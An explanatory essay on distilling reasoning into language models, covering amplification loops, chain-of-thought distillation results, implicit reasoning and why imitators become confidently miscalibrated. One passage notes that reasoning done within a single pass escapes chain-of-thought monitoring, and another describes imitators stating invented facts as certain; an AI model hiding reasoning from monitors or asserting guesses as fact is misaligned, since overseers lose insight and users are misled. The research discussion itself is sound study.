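If every question splits into ten parts, the first team's answer draws on ten quick judgments. With perfect distillation, each assistant in the second round would match a whole first-round team, so the second team's answer would draw on a hundred judgments, and the sixth team's on a million. The model trained to copy that team would have to produce the same answer in one pass. A network of fixed depth cannot do this for every kind of question, so at some point the copy must fall short of the team unless the models grow or write out more of their reasoning.

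In Go, the result of each game corrects a network that has learned something false. In Christiano's loop, only the person's own judgment can correct such errors. Suppose that $M_0$ gets 1% of its questions wrong, that one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong, and that the person never notices. The first team is then wrong 10% of the time, and the second team, which works with perfect copies of the first, is wrong 63% of the time. The person would have to catch most of the errors, for instance by asking the same thing in several ways and comparing the replies. Even if the answers stayed accurate, the models might not keep the person's aims from one round to the next.

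## Copying reasoning that is written out

If a demonstrator writes out its reasoning, the learner can copy the steps and write just as many of its own. This closes most of the computation gap in theory, and for many problems in practice too. Small models have become strong at mathematics this way.

### Small models trained on long traces

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a large model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and a required format. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions became much longer as it learned to check its work and try alternatives. DeepSeek then built a successor, R1, whose reasoning was easier to read, and trained smaller models to imitate R1's traces. *100 Days After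 DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the scores.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, imitating R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| 7 billion, imitating R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| 14 billion, imitating R1 | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| 32 billion, imitating R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% |

At 32 billion parameters, copying the traces worked much better than discovering good reasoning by trial and error through reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning after copying raised a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 55.5% to 69.8%.

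Later student models are smaller and score higher. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 448,000 examples from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. It scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. Some of the improvement over the R1 students probably comes from a stronger starting model.

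It is less clear what the students learn from the traces. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They trained some students only on the 22,222 correct attempts and others only on the 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on incorrect attempts were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. They also improved on the training problems. One base model's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6% on problems for which its training data contained only wrong answers, compared with 36.4% for its counterpart trained on right answers.

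Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and apply it to knowledge they already have. That fits the results, but it does not mean bad steps are harmless. An attempt with a wrong final answer may contain one mistake among many correct steps. Wrong attempts also come more often from harder problems, which could make them more instructive. These students could already carry out most of the individual steps, so a harder test is whether traces can teach a procedure the learner does not have.

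### Nine tasks with known solvers

Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, ran this test on nine tasks from a public competition. The same computer programs generate the problems in both the training set and the hidden test set. Patel worked out how each program operates and wrote a solver for each task that narrated its steps in words. Patel then trained Nemotron-3-Nano on these narrations. The model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3.5 billion are active at a time. Training adjusted only a low-rank adapter, a comparatively small set of added weights. The trained model could write up to 7,680 tokens per problem.

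| Task | Before training | Solver | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 95.9% | 100% | about 100% |
| Unit conversion | 74.5% | 100% | about 100% |
| Distance in free fall | 58.5% | 100% | about 100% |
| Substitution cipher | 30.6% | 100% | about 99% |
| Hidden rule on 8-bit strings | 8.0% | 98.9% | 67.8% |
| Equations, operator seen in the examples | 28.7% | 95.1% | 83% |
| Equations, new operator | 3.7% | 20.6% | 18% |
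| Cryptarithm, operator seen in the examples | 0.3% | 71% | 1–7% |
| Cryptarithm, new operator | 0.0% | 59% | 2% |

The first four tasks transferred almost perfectly. Their solvers go fairly directly from question to answer. In unit conversion, for example, the solver fits a line to two worked examples and applies it to the new number. The equations with a new operator show an information gap. Nothing in the problem reveals what the new symbol means, so the solver can only guess the most common operation, and the trained model does about as well.

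A cryptarithm problem, by contrast, consists of a few equations in which each symbol stands for an unknown digit, each operator sign stands for an unknown operation, and the numbers may be written backward. No single equation determines a digit, so the solver has to guess an assignment, check it against all the equations and backtrack when it fails. The solver gets 71% of problems right when the examples include the operator in question, and many of the remaining problems have several consistent solutions.

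Patel tried eleven ways of narrating this search, and accuracy never exceeded 7%. The share of answers cut off by the token limit ranged from 87% to 1% across them while accuracy hardly changed, so the limit was not the main obstacle. Reinforcement learning also failed, because the model solved real problems so rarely that there was almost nothing to reward.

### Verdicts that ignore the evidence

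To find out what was going wrong, Patel audited 7,566 lines from 100 of the trained model's attempts. On a typical line, the model does arithmetic on a candidate and then gives a verdict to keep or drop it. On the lines that eliminate candidates, the arithmetic was right 97% to 100% of the time, but the verdict followed from it only 16% to 57% of the time, depending on the type of line. For the most common type, the arithmetic was always right and the verdict was right 35% of the time. In one example, the model needed a product ending in 4. It correctly noted that 6 × 4 ends in 4, listed three more products and concluded that none matched.

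A search fails if it makes many errors like this. If a solution depended on three independent verdicts, each with a 35% chance of being right, all three would be right only about 4% of the time.

Patel calls the failure "verdict-as-token". In the training traces, the phrase "none matches" appears only where it is true, so the model can learn it as a stock ending without learning the comparison that justifies it. In the example, the solver appears to stop listing as soon as it finds a match, so a training list that runs to the end always means there was none. The learner might therefore predict the verdict from whether the list runs to the end. That cue is wrong when the learner writes its own list and continues past a match. The corridor learners that relied on their own first step made a similar mistake.

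The training loss fell almost to zero even in rounds where the model failed nearly every new problem, because the loss is measured on the solver's text, where the shortcut works.

### Taking the search out

Patel then trained the model again on the same kind of problem, this time giving it some or all of the cipher key, which says which symbol stands for which digit. Accuracy was 3% without the key, 4.8% with half of it and 57.1% with all of it. The last two figures come from only 42 problems, but the 95% confidence interval for the full key starts at 42%. With the full key, each step is a lookup or a calculation. With half the key, the model still has to do some searching, and its verdicts remain unreliable.

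The task with 8-bit strings shows that a model can learn some searches. The model has to find a hidden rule from examples, and the rule combines up to three shifted or rotated copies of the input. After training on Patel's hand-written traces, the model scored about 5%, no better than before training. Patel already knew the rule when writing the traces, so he stated it without showing how to find it. Training on the model's own successful attempts, as in STaR, worked much better. Over two rounds, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 67.8%, and the share of attempts that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6% to 0.2%.

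Patel's explanation is that the model's own traces contain searches it can perform. Style may also have contributed. Some hand-written traces opened with words the model would not normally use. The model could predict the rest of the trace well when given the opening, but it never began that way on its own, so it never used the procedure. The model's own traces avoid this problem, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. The cryptarithm traces opened in the model's usual style, so their failure needs another explanation.

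The winning team avoided the full search and scored 92%. Patel's best adapter scored 85%, which was also the median among 4,355 teams. A cryptarithm can have about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations, far too many to write out, but the pattern of repeated symbols in an equation narrows the options. The winners calculated in advance which digits and operations could produce each pattern, and compiled a catalog of 4,205 patterns with a short list of candidates for each. The model memorized this catalog in training. To solve a problem, it recalls the lists for the equations, starts with the shortest and checks each candidate against the other equations. The team used the same method for the 8-bit task, with a catalog of 5,238 rule sequences.

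The catalog amortizes search, since the team did most of the searching before the model saw the question. Like a memorized multiplication table, it does not cover longer problems or new kinds of equation.

### How much the study proves

Patel's experiments show that one model could not learn a long search within 7,680 tokens, which is less than the paper's title claims. When Patel narrated the backtracking step by step, the model looped and ran out of tokens on 64% to 72% of problems, sometimes repeating an attempt it had already made. Patel argues that cryptarithm has no faithful step-by-step derivation for a model to imitate, because steps that the model can reliably perform without guessing solve only 1 problem in 659. But a search is also a step-by-step computation if the written steps include every guess and contradiction, since the next move then follows from what is written. Gai and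 colleagues' larger students matched a search after training on such records, and the winning team's model runs a short search with backtracking.

The adapter is another limitation, because changing so few weights may be enough to bring out an existing skill but not to install a new one. Patel trained three other models with 3 to 21 billion parameters on the same traces, and they solved 1% to 4% of the problems. This makes Nemotron's unusual architecture an unlikely cause of the low scores, but all three used adapters of the same rank, so the adapter could still be the cause. Patel also tested two larger models without training them on the traces, and they solved at most 5% of the problems. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, is well behind current models.

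The study also has a single author and uses one benchmark, with one training run per setting. Its figures are not entirely consistent. The abstract gives the top of the range for verdicts as 57%, but one chart gives it as 51%. Still, a mistake in training is unlikely to explain the main result. An independent team that used nearly the same method also scored 85% in the competition, and the effect of revealing the key is far too large to be chance.

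### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

Some students learn poorly from traces that work well for other students. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters often did better after training on short traces than on long ones, and on traces from weaker teachers than from stronger ones. Mixing long and short traces, or traces from strong and weak teachers, reduced the problem. Li, Yue and colleagues updated all the weights of students below 14 billion parameters, so low-rank adapters cannot explain the result for small models.

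For very small models, shortening the traces may not be enough to make training on them helpful. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, averaged the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions to make teachers whose solutions varied in length. They trained students of about half a billion to one billion parameters on each teacher's solutions, and the students scored lower than before training in 41 of 54 settings. Accuracy rose as the solutions became shorter, but mostly because more answers finished before the token limit. Even training on solutions from the unmixed short-answer models made the students worse in six of nine pairings. The experiments used adapters, and every teacher could solve the problems. Since even the short-answer models could solve them, the long traces were longer than necessary.

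Kim and colleagues also found that they could transfer the style of long reasoning without its benefits. They identified directions in the adapters' weights associated with long, reflective solutions and added them, at double strength, to a student trained on short answers. The student then began to write "wait" and similar phrases but rarely finished a solution.

A more direct way to test whether a trace suits a student is to have the student continue it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, show a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution $y$ and let it try to finish four times from each point. Prefix recovery is the share of the twelve attempts that reach the right answer:

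$$R_s(y) = \frac{1}{12} \sum_{f} \sum_{k=1}^{4} V\big(y_{1:\lfloor fT \rfloor} \oplus \hat y_{f,s}^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the solution, $f$ is the fraction shown, $\hat y$ is the continuation written by student $s$, $\oplus$ joins the two pieces of text, and $V$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If a student always fails from the first point, succeeds half the time from the second, and always succeeds from the third, its recovery is 50%.

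They applied the test to 1,000 solutions. They had labeled half of these fragile and half robust, based on how well a small student handled the problems.

| Student | All solutions | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

The same correct solution can therefore be easy for one student to continue and hard for another. The narrowing gap between robust and fragile solutions is less informative, because a split based on a small student's failures will look widest for that student. Recovery also partly reflects how hard the problem is, since the untrained student's success rate and the solution's length explain about 60% of the variation in recovery.

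Recovery seems to matter for training. Li, Guo and colleagues compared ordinary cloning with reverse-divergence training on the teacher's full probabilities. Using the full probabilities raised accuracy on one benchmark by 15.8 points when the students learned from fragile solutions and by 8.8 points when they learned from more stable ones. Cloning a single recorded path thus appears to work worst when the student cannot easily continue that path. The solutions were short and came from school-level problems, so the gains may differ for traces of many thousands of tokens.

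### What makes a trace usable

A trace is usable if the learner can compute each step from what is already written. Long traces from a strong teacher can be unusable when the teacher does too much computation between one line and the next, because a small student then has to predict a line it cannot derive.

Traces written with the answer as a hint fail in another way, because their steps may depend on the answer, which the learner is not given. Such a trace may simply assert the answer or jump to it. Developers use these traces, as STaR does, for problems that ordinary sampling fails to solve. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B failed all 64 attempts on about 13% of AIME 2025 problems.

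In *CoTranslator*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse students do when the teacher has seen the answer before writing its solutions. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro both the question and the answer, told it to hide that it had seen the answer, and trained six students on the solutions it wrote. Across six mathematics benchmarks, these students averaged 5.5 to 8.6 points less than students trained on correct solutions written from the question alone. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on traces from another teacher, Kimi-K3, which tended to reveal the answer early, averaged only 7.4%. The same student averaged 26.2% when trained on Kimi-K3 traces that a separate model had rewritten to resemble solutions written without the answer.

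Another remedy is to keep only the part of the trace that the student needs. In *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the student judges how much of a DeepSeek-R1 trace it needs to solve the problem. It then finishes the solution, and training uses only the combined traces that reach the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 39.6% on four sets of problems after this training and 36.0% after training on full traces. The benefit may come from the shorter teacher text or from the student's own verified continuations, which also helped in Patel's 8-bit task.

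Patel's cryptarithm traces show that a model can fail to learn the intended computation from a usable trace. Some designs put the evidence for each verdict on the same line, and the model could easily compare two digits, but it still learned to give verdicts without using the evidence. Training also has to make the intended computation the easiest way to predict the next step.

A student gains most from steps it would not have produced but can follow once it sees them, so the most predictable traces are not the best ones to train on. Yan and colleagues compared two sets of 50,000 solutions from the same teacher, one sampled conservatively and one with more variety. The varied set was harder to predict and its training loss stayed higher, but it raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 71.9% to 76.1%. It also helped to select solutions with many sentences to which the teacher assigned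 high probability and the student low probability.

Even after training on suitable traces, a student has to continue from its own text, which may contain mistakes the teacher would not have made. Yan and colleagues had a trained student solve its training problems again, limiting each attempt to one and a half times the length of the teacher's solution. The student exceeded the limit more often when the teacher's solution was longer.

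## Learning answers without the reasoning behind them

Many training records contain a conclusion and none of the work that led to it. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the demonstrator's reasoning and $y$ the final answer. If $x$ is 12 × 34, then $z$ might be "48 + 360" and $y$ is 408. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes training on written steps as fitting two factors, the reasoning given the question and the answer given both:

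$$P(y, z \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

When the record leaves out $z$, the learner can only fit

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

A learner that sees only questions $x$ and answers $y$ is trained to match the demonstrator's distribution over answers, averaged over every line of reasoning $z$ the demonstrator might have followed. This averaging can help. If the demonstrator answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a learner that matches the average and picks the most probable answer gets it right every time. But the learner has to produce $y$ from $x$ without writing any intermediate steps, and nothing in the data indicates what $z$ was.

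### Deleting the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the reasoning on purpose. They first trained GPT-2 Small, a network with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, to write out the steps of long multiplication. They then deleted the steps from the beginning of the chain, eight tokens for each pass through the training data, and kept training. Once $s$ of the $m$ tokens are gone, the loss is

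$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1:m} \mid x)$$

After the last deletion, the model goes straight from the question to the answer. The table gives the share of exactly correct products. The third row is the 2023 method, which trains a student to reproduce a teacher's internal states instead of its words.

| Training of GPT-2 Small | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out the steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
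| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitates internal states | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Steps deleted gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The networks in the second and fourth rows have the same layers and write the same digits. So weights that solve nine-digit multiplication exist, and training on answers alone did not find them. Memorization can't explain the fourth row, because the model trained on 808,000 problems of each size and there are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ pairs of nine-digit numbers. The model can do some computation while writing the answer, because it writes the product one digit at a time, starting with the last, and each digit gets its own forward pass.

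The deletion has to be slow. Training on seven-digit problems did not converge when 16 tokens were deleted per pass instead of eight. Even at the slower pace, one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed never recovered from a drop in accuracy. Deleting from the end of the chain also worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. On 11-digit problems, the network could not learn to answer with the whole chain deleted, but with part of it still written out, it was right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out everything.

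Deng and colleagues had less success with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 38% after training on answers only and 51% after gradual deletion. For Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the scores were 74%, 28% and 31%, so gradual deletion kept almost none of the benefit of writing out the steps.

### Which procedures compressed into direct answers

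Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, skipped the gradual schedule. The title borrows the psychologists' terms for deliberate and automatic thinking. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions with the help of a slow procedure, mostly kept the answers on which repeated runs agreed, threw away the intermediate text and trained the same model to give those answers directly. They tried four procedures:

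- Rephrase and Respond restates the question before answering it.
- System 2 Attention rewrites the prompt to remove misleading or irrelevant material.
- Branch-Solve-Merge judges a response on several criteria separately and averages the scores.
- Chain of thought works through the problem step by step.

| Procedure and task | Direct answer | With the procedure | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
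| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with a biased prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The first three procedures compressed well. Branch-Solve-Merge needed about 2,100 tokens per judgment, and the trained model beat it using only four. More than half of the gain on the last-letter task came from practice at the task rather than from the slow procedure, since a control model trained on its own filtered direct answers reached 69.5%. Filtering also contributed to the last-letter result, which was 87.5% when the model was trained on unfiltered answers.

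Yu, Xu and colleagues could not compress chain of thought on word problems at all. They conclude that such problems need a different kind of reasoning, but they also trained on only 7,461 question-and-answer pairs, of which only 57% had the right answer. Deng and colleagues' Mistral 7B, a tenth the size of their model, reached 38% accuracy after training on 378,000 examples with answers alone. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the failure came from the data.

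### What current models can do without writing

Both experiments used models that are now old, and theory does not say where the limit lies for newer ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* discusses a theorem that guarantees failure on a task of depth $L$ when

$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the numerical precision in bits and $n$ the input length. With 32 heads, 128 dimensions and 16 bits, the left side is $2^{16}$. Even for $L = 1$, the input would have to be $2^{256}$ tokens long before the theorem applied. The practical limit has to come from measurement.

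In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, making them state the answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them this way, compared with 91% when it could reason first. Greenblatt also had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for AIME. After reading each problem five times, the model solved about half of those rated at three to four minutes. The ratings are a model's guesses, so this figure is rough, but such problems take a good deal more than mental arithmetic. One of the problems it solved asks for the area of a trapezoid, given its legs, diagonals and longer base.

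Reading the problem five times raised the overall score from 45% to 51%. Filler tokens, or text unrelated to the problem, worked about as well. Counting to 300 before answering gave 51%, a row of dots 50%, and 300 words of dummy Latin 51%. Greenblatt estimates that repetition lets a capable model solve problems about 1.3 times as long. The effect is larger on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

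| Model | Answer at once | Problem stated 10 times | Counting to 100 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |

Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain. Gemini's drop in the last column may be an artifact of the test, because Google does not let users turn off Gemini's reasoning and Greenblatt had to work around that.

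It is surprising that meaningless text helps. A proof by He and colleagues shows that neither filler nor a restated question can replace a written chain of reasoning. With either one, accuracy stays under the ceiling for a network with no chain, and it falls to chance on a fully serial task. Filler can still help if models normally perform below that ceiling. Extra tokens give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, although they don't lengthen the sequence of steps that can build on one another. Repetition may also help because a model reads from left to right, so it processes the start of a problem before it reaches the question. A second copy lets it process the start again after it has read the whole problem.

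Another test requires models to recall facts in sequence without chain of thought. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asks questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. This takes two hops, because the model must recall the age and then the element. GPT-4 got 10% of two-hop questions and 4% of three-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%, which rose to 60% and 34% with filler tokens. Every model he tested was at or near chance on four hops.

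These figures understate what the newest models can do. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on harder multi-hop problems, again with no written reasoning. Sol did badly on all of them, while Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The author chose the problems to be instructive, so the results do not give an overall success rate.

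The trend also matters for safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a written chain of thought is worth monitoring because sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through it. As models manage more reasoning in a single pass, less of it has to appear in the chain.

### When developers hide the reasoning

Training data now often contains answers without reasoning, because commercial reasoning models may return only an answer and a brief solution. A student trained on those outputs gets $y$ and at most fragments of $z$. It starts where Deng and colleagues' schedule ends, but without having first learned the full steps. The answers can still be used to check reasoning the student generates, as in STaR.

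A brief solution is better than none, much as the partly deleted chain was for 11-digit multiplication. But Deng and colleagues kept a continuous stretch of the calculation, whereas a summary keeps what a human reader would want to know and may omit the one step that the student cannot do alone.

Hidden reasoning can also contain facts that the teacher looked up, so the student may lack information as well as computation. If the teacher checked a database to see which of four equally likely warehouses held an item, a student without that result will be wrong at least 75% of the time, whatever its size. Singh and colleagues recommend using the small model only to turn the question into a structured query, and leaving the lookup and calculation to ordinary software. If that software is reliable, the system fails only when the model gets the query wrong.

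Some researchers try to reconstruct the missing reasoning. In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) trained students on detailed explanations built from what a teacher shows publicly. Across two teachers, two students and four mathematics and coding benchmarks, these students had the highest score in 14 of 16 comparisons with three existing methods. They also beat students trained on a single overall explanation in all 16. Explanations with wrong final answers could still be useful if their intermediate steps were valid, and breaking the steps down further added little.

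An explanation rebuilt from an answer is new text and need not match what the teacher computed. It can also repeat the answer's faults. Yu, Wang and Wang give the example of the equation $\sqrt{(x-1)^2} = 2$ with the answer $x = 3$. An explanation written to justify that answer can include a correct check of it but omit the second solution, $x = -1$. Such faults matter more for the student than whether the explanation matches the hidden trace, since a wrong but plausible step is as easy to imitate as a right one. In the results, students usually learn more from rebuilt explanations than from simpler substitutes. The study doesn't establish how much of the original reasoning's value these explanations recover, because it used only its teachers' public text, not their reasoning traces.

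### Which reasoning a learner can do without

The length of a written chain does not reliably predict whether a model can internalize it. The nine-digit multiplications took 246 tokens, and GPT-2 Small internalized nearly all of them. The GSM8K chains had a median of about 20 tokens, yet much larger models internalized them only in part. The likely reason is that long multiplication always follows the same procedure and consists mostly of partial products that do not depend on one another. In a word problem, each step tends to need the previous result, and the order of operations changes from problem to problem. The procedures that were successfully compressed in Yu, Xu and colleagues' experiment look more like multiplication, since Branch-Solve-Merge scores its criteria independently and the last letter of one word does not depend on the next.

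Greenblatt's fact questions separate the two kinds of work more clearly. Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, with 86% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equaled such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89% to 36%. The model can recall the two numbers at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the total, and adding that sequential step lowered accuracy far more than adding a second fact did. Recall seems to use up much of the available depth. When the prompt contained tables of all the facts needed, and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of those with four hops.

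A model that has seen an answer often enough can give it without reasoning. Greenblatt had to discard several well-known sets of competition problems because Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on them without reasoning, and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. Repetition may also make facts easier to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of them without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one of the two was a natural fact, learned from ordinary text. Natural facts have usually appeared many times and in many wordings, which could explain the difference, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

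A gradual schedule helps most when it follows the structure of the computation. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* analyzes the parity problem, in which the learner does not know which bits count. Suppose 64 of them do. The written solution combines them in pairs, then combines the 32 results in pairs, and so on for six levels. The training schedule deletes a whole level at a time, so it needs only six stages, compared with about 63 if the intermediate results were deleted one by one. The first stage shows every level and trains the first layer. Each later stage hides one more level, which the layers trained so far compute internally, and trains the next layer to combine those results. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the length of the input, as it does when the steps stay written out. The proof covers a simplified transformer whose attention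 pattern already reflects the levels of the tree, so its designers must know how the computation divides before training begins.

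## Does the gap produce confident guessing?

A learner that cannot work out the demonstrator's answer still has to write something. In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), AI researcher Leo Gao argued that such a learner in effect makes up the missing information and then acts as if it had observed it. His argument is based on the mixture optimum, which is the average of the demonstrator's behavior over all the cases the learner cannot tell apart.

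One way to draw an action from this average is to pick a value for the hidden context at random, in proportion to its probability, and then do what the demonstrator would do after seeing that value. Suppose an assistant checks a calendar and writes "The meeting is at 3". A model that copies the assistant without seeing the calendar picks a plausible time and states it just as confidently, because the assistant never had a reason to write "I think".

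A demonstrator who already has the facts seldom asks for them, so a learner imitating that demonstrator seldom asks either, even though it needs to. Gao's main worry is that if the people who set up the task forget to supply a fact, the model will fill in a value without telling anyone. A learner that knows more than the demonstrator asks for things it does not need, which does less damage.

Gao also extends the argument to computation. Suppose a right answer to a sum earns 1 point, and using a calculator that is always right loses 0.05 points. The calculator is worth using whenever the chance of getting the sum right unaided is below 95%. A demonstrator who is right 99% of the time should not use it. A learner that copies this habit but is right only half the time earns an average of 0.5 points per sum, instead of the 0.95 it would earn with the calculator. The learner has the same information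 as the demonstrator, because both saw the same sum.

### Calibrated answers in confident words

Gao's title is compatible with the earlier result that log loss favors a calibrated learner, though the two seem to conflict. That result concerns the learner's probabilities, which are calibrated in the multiplication example, and anyone who asked the same question twenty times would see that the learner was guessing. Gao's title is about the wording of each answer, and the learner words each one the way a demonstrator who had done the multiplication would.

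Imitation also fixes how often the learner expresses doubt. Let $u$ be any response of that kind, such as "I don't know", a question or a look-up. With $z$ for what the learner sees, $r$ for the hidden context and $q$ for the demonstrator's policy, averaging the mixture optimum $p^*$ over all situations gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[p^*(u \mid z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z,r}\big[q(u \mid z, r)\big]$$

The left side is the learner's rate of doubt and the right side is the demonstrator's. They are equal however little the learner knows. If the demonstrator declines 2% of questions and the learner knows the answers to half of all questions, the learner also declines 2%, and about 49% of its responses are wrong answers stated as facts. At best, the learner can learn to decline the questions the demonstrator found hard, which may not be the ones that are hard for the learner.

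A learner that lacks only computation can sometimes catch its own wrong guess by doing a little more work. The multiplication learner wrote 29,413,568 for 4,738 × 6,291. The true product must be a multiple of 9 because 6,291 is, but the digits of the learner's answer add up to 38, so its answer is not. No such check exists for an invented meeting time. But a learner picks up the habit of checking from demonstrations that contain checks, and a demonstrator who is sure of the answer has little reason to include any.

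### Treating a guess as evidence

A guess does more harm if the model then builds on it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box. The expert's records therefore show each box being opened half the time, always followed by the prize. A sequence model that learns from these records and then acts by itself opens a box at random and predicts the prize with certainty, although its real chance is 50%.

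The mistake lies in how the model updates on its own action. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened. If the expert chose, then the choice reveals the location:

$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$$

If the model chose without knowing $\theta$, the choice reveals nothing. Causal inference writes such an action as $\mathrm{do}(a)$:

$$P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta = a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

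Ordinary next-token prediction uses the first formula for everything in the text so far, including what the model wrote itself.

Drawing a value of $\theta$ at random and acting on it is a well-known exploration method called Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues show that it converges to the expert's behavior under broad conditions, if the agent learns from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. The two-step procedure in Gao's argument is also Thompson sampling. A guess therefore does lasting harm mainly when the learner later treats it as proof, as learners in earlier experiments did with their own first move.

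The delusion disappears when the observations already reveal $\theta$, because the action then adds no information about it. A reasoner with unlimited time is always in this position with a mathematics problem, because the question determines the answer. When a learner has too little computation to work out a product from the question, its best evidence is the number after the equals sign, which is almost always right in its training text. It may then treat its own wrong number as equally reliable and base the rest of a derivation on it. Ortega and colleagues prove their result for hidden variables, so applying it to hard arithmetic is an inference.

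### Teachers that have seen the solution

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues measured how expressions of doubt change when the demonstrator can see the solution. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the small models that imitate R1, and 100 competition problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted ten words that usually signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in responses written with different amounts of help.

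| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution's final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Much of the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from the responses being a seventh as long, but expressions of doubt also became a third as frequent per token. Telling the model to include as much uncertainty as possible raised the count only to 31.4.

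They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own responses. All were correct, and the only difference was the help the model had when it wrote them.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Responses written unaided | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Responses written with the full solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

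The model thus lost more than half its score on AIME 2024 by imitating correct reasoning. The lack of doubt in that reasoning is only one possible reason. The aided responses were about 2,000 tokens long and the unaided ones about 12,000, so the model also learned to stop sooner. Some steps in the aided responses may have made sense only to a writer who already knew how the solution would proceed.

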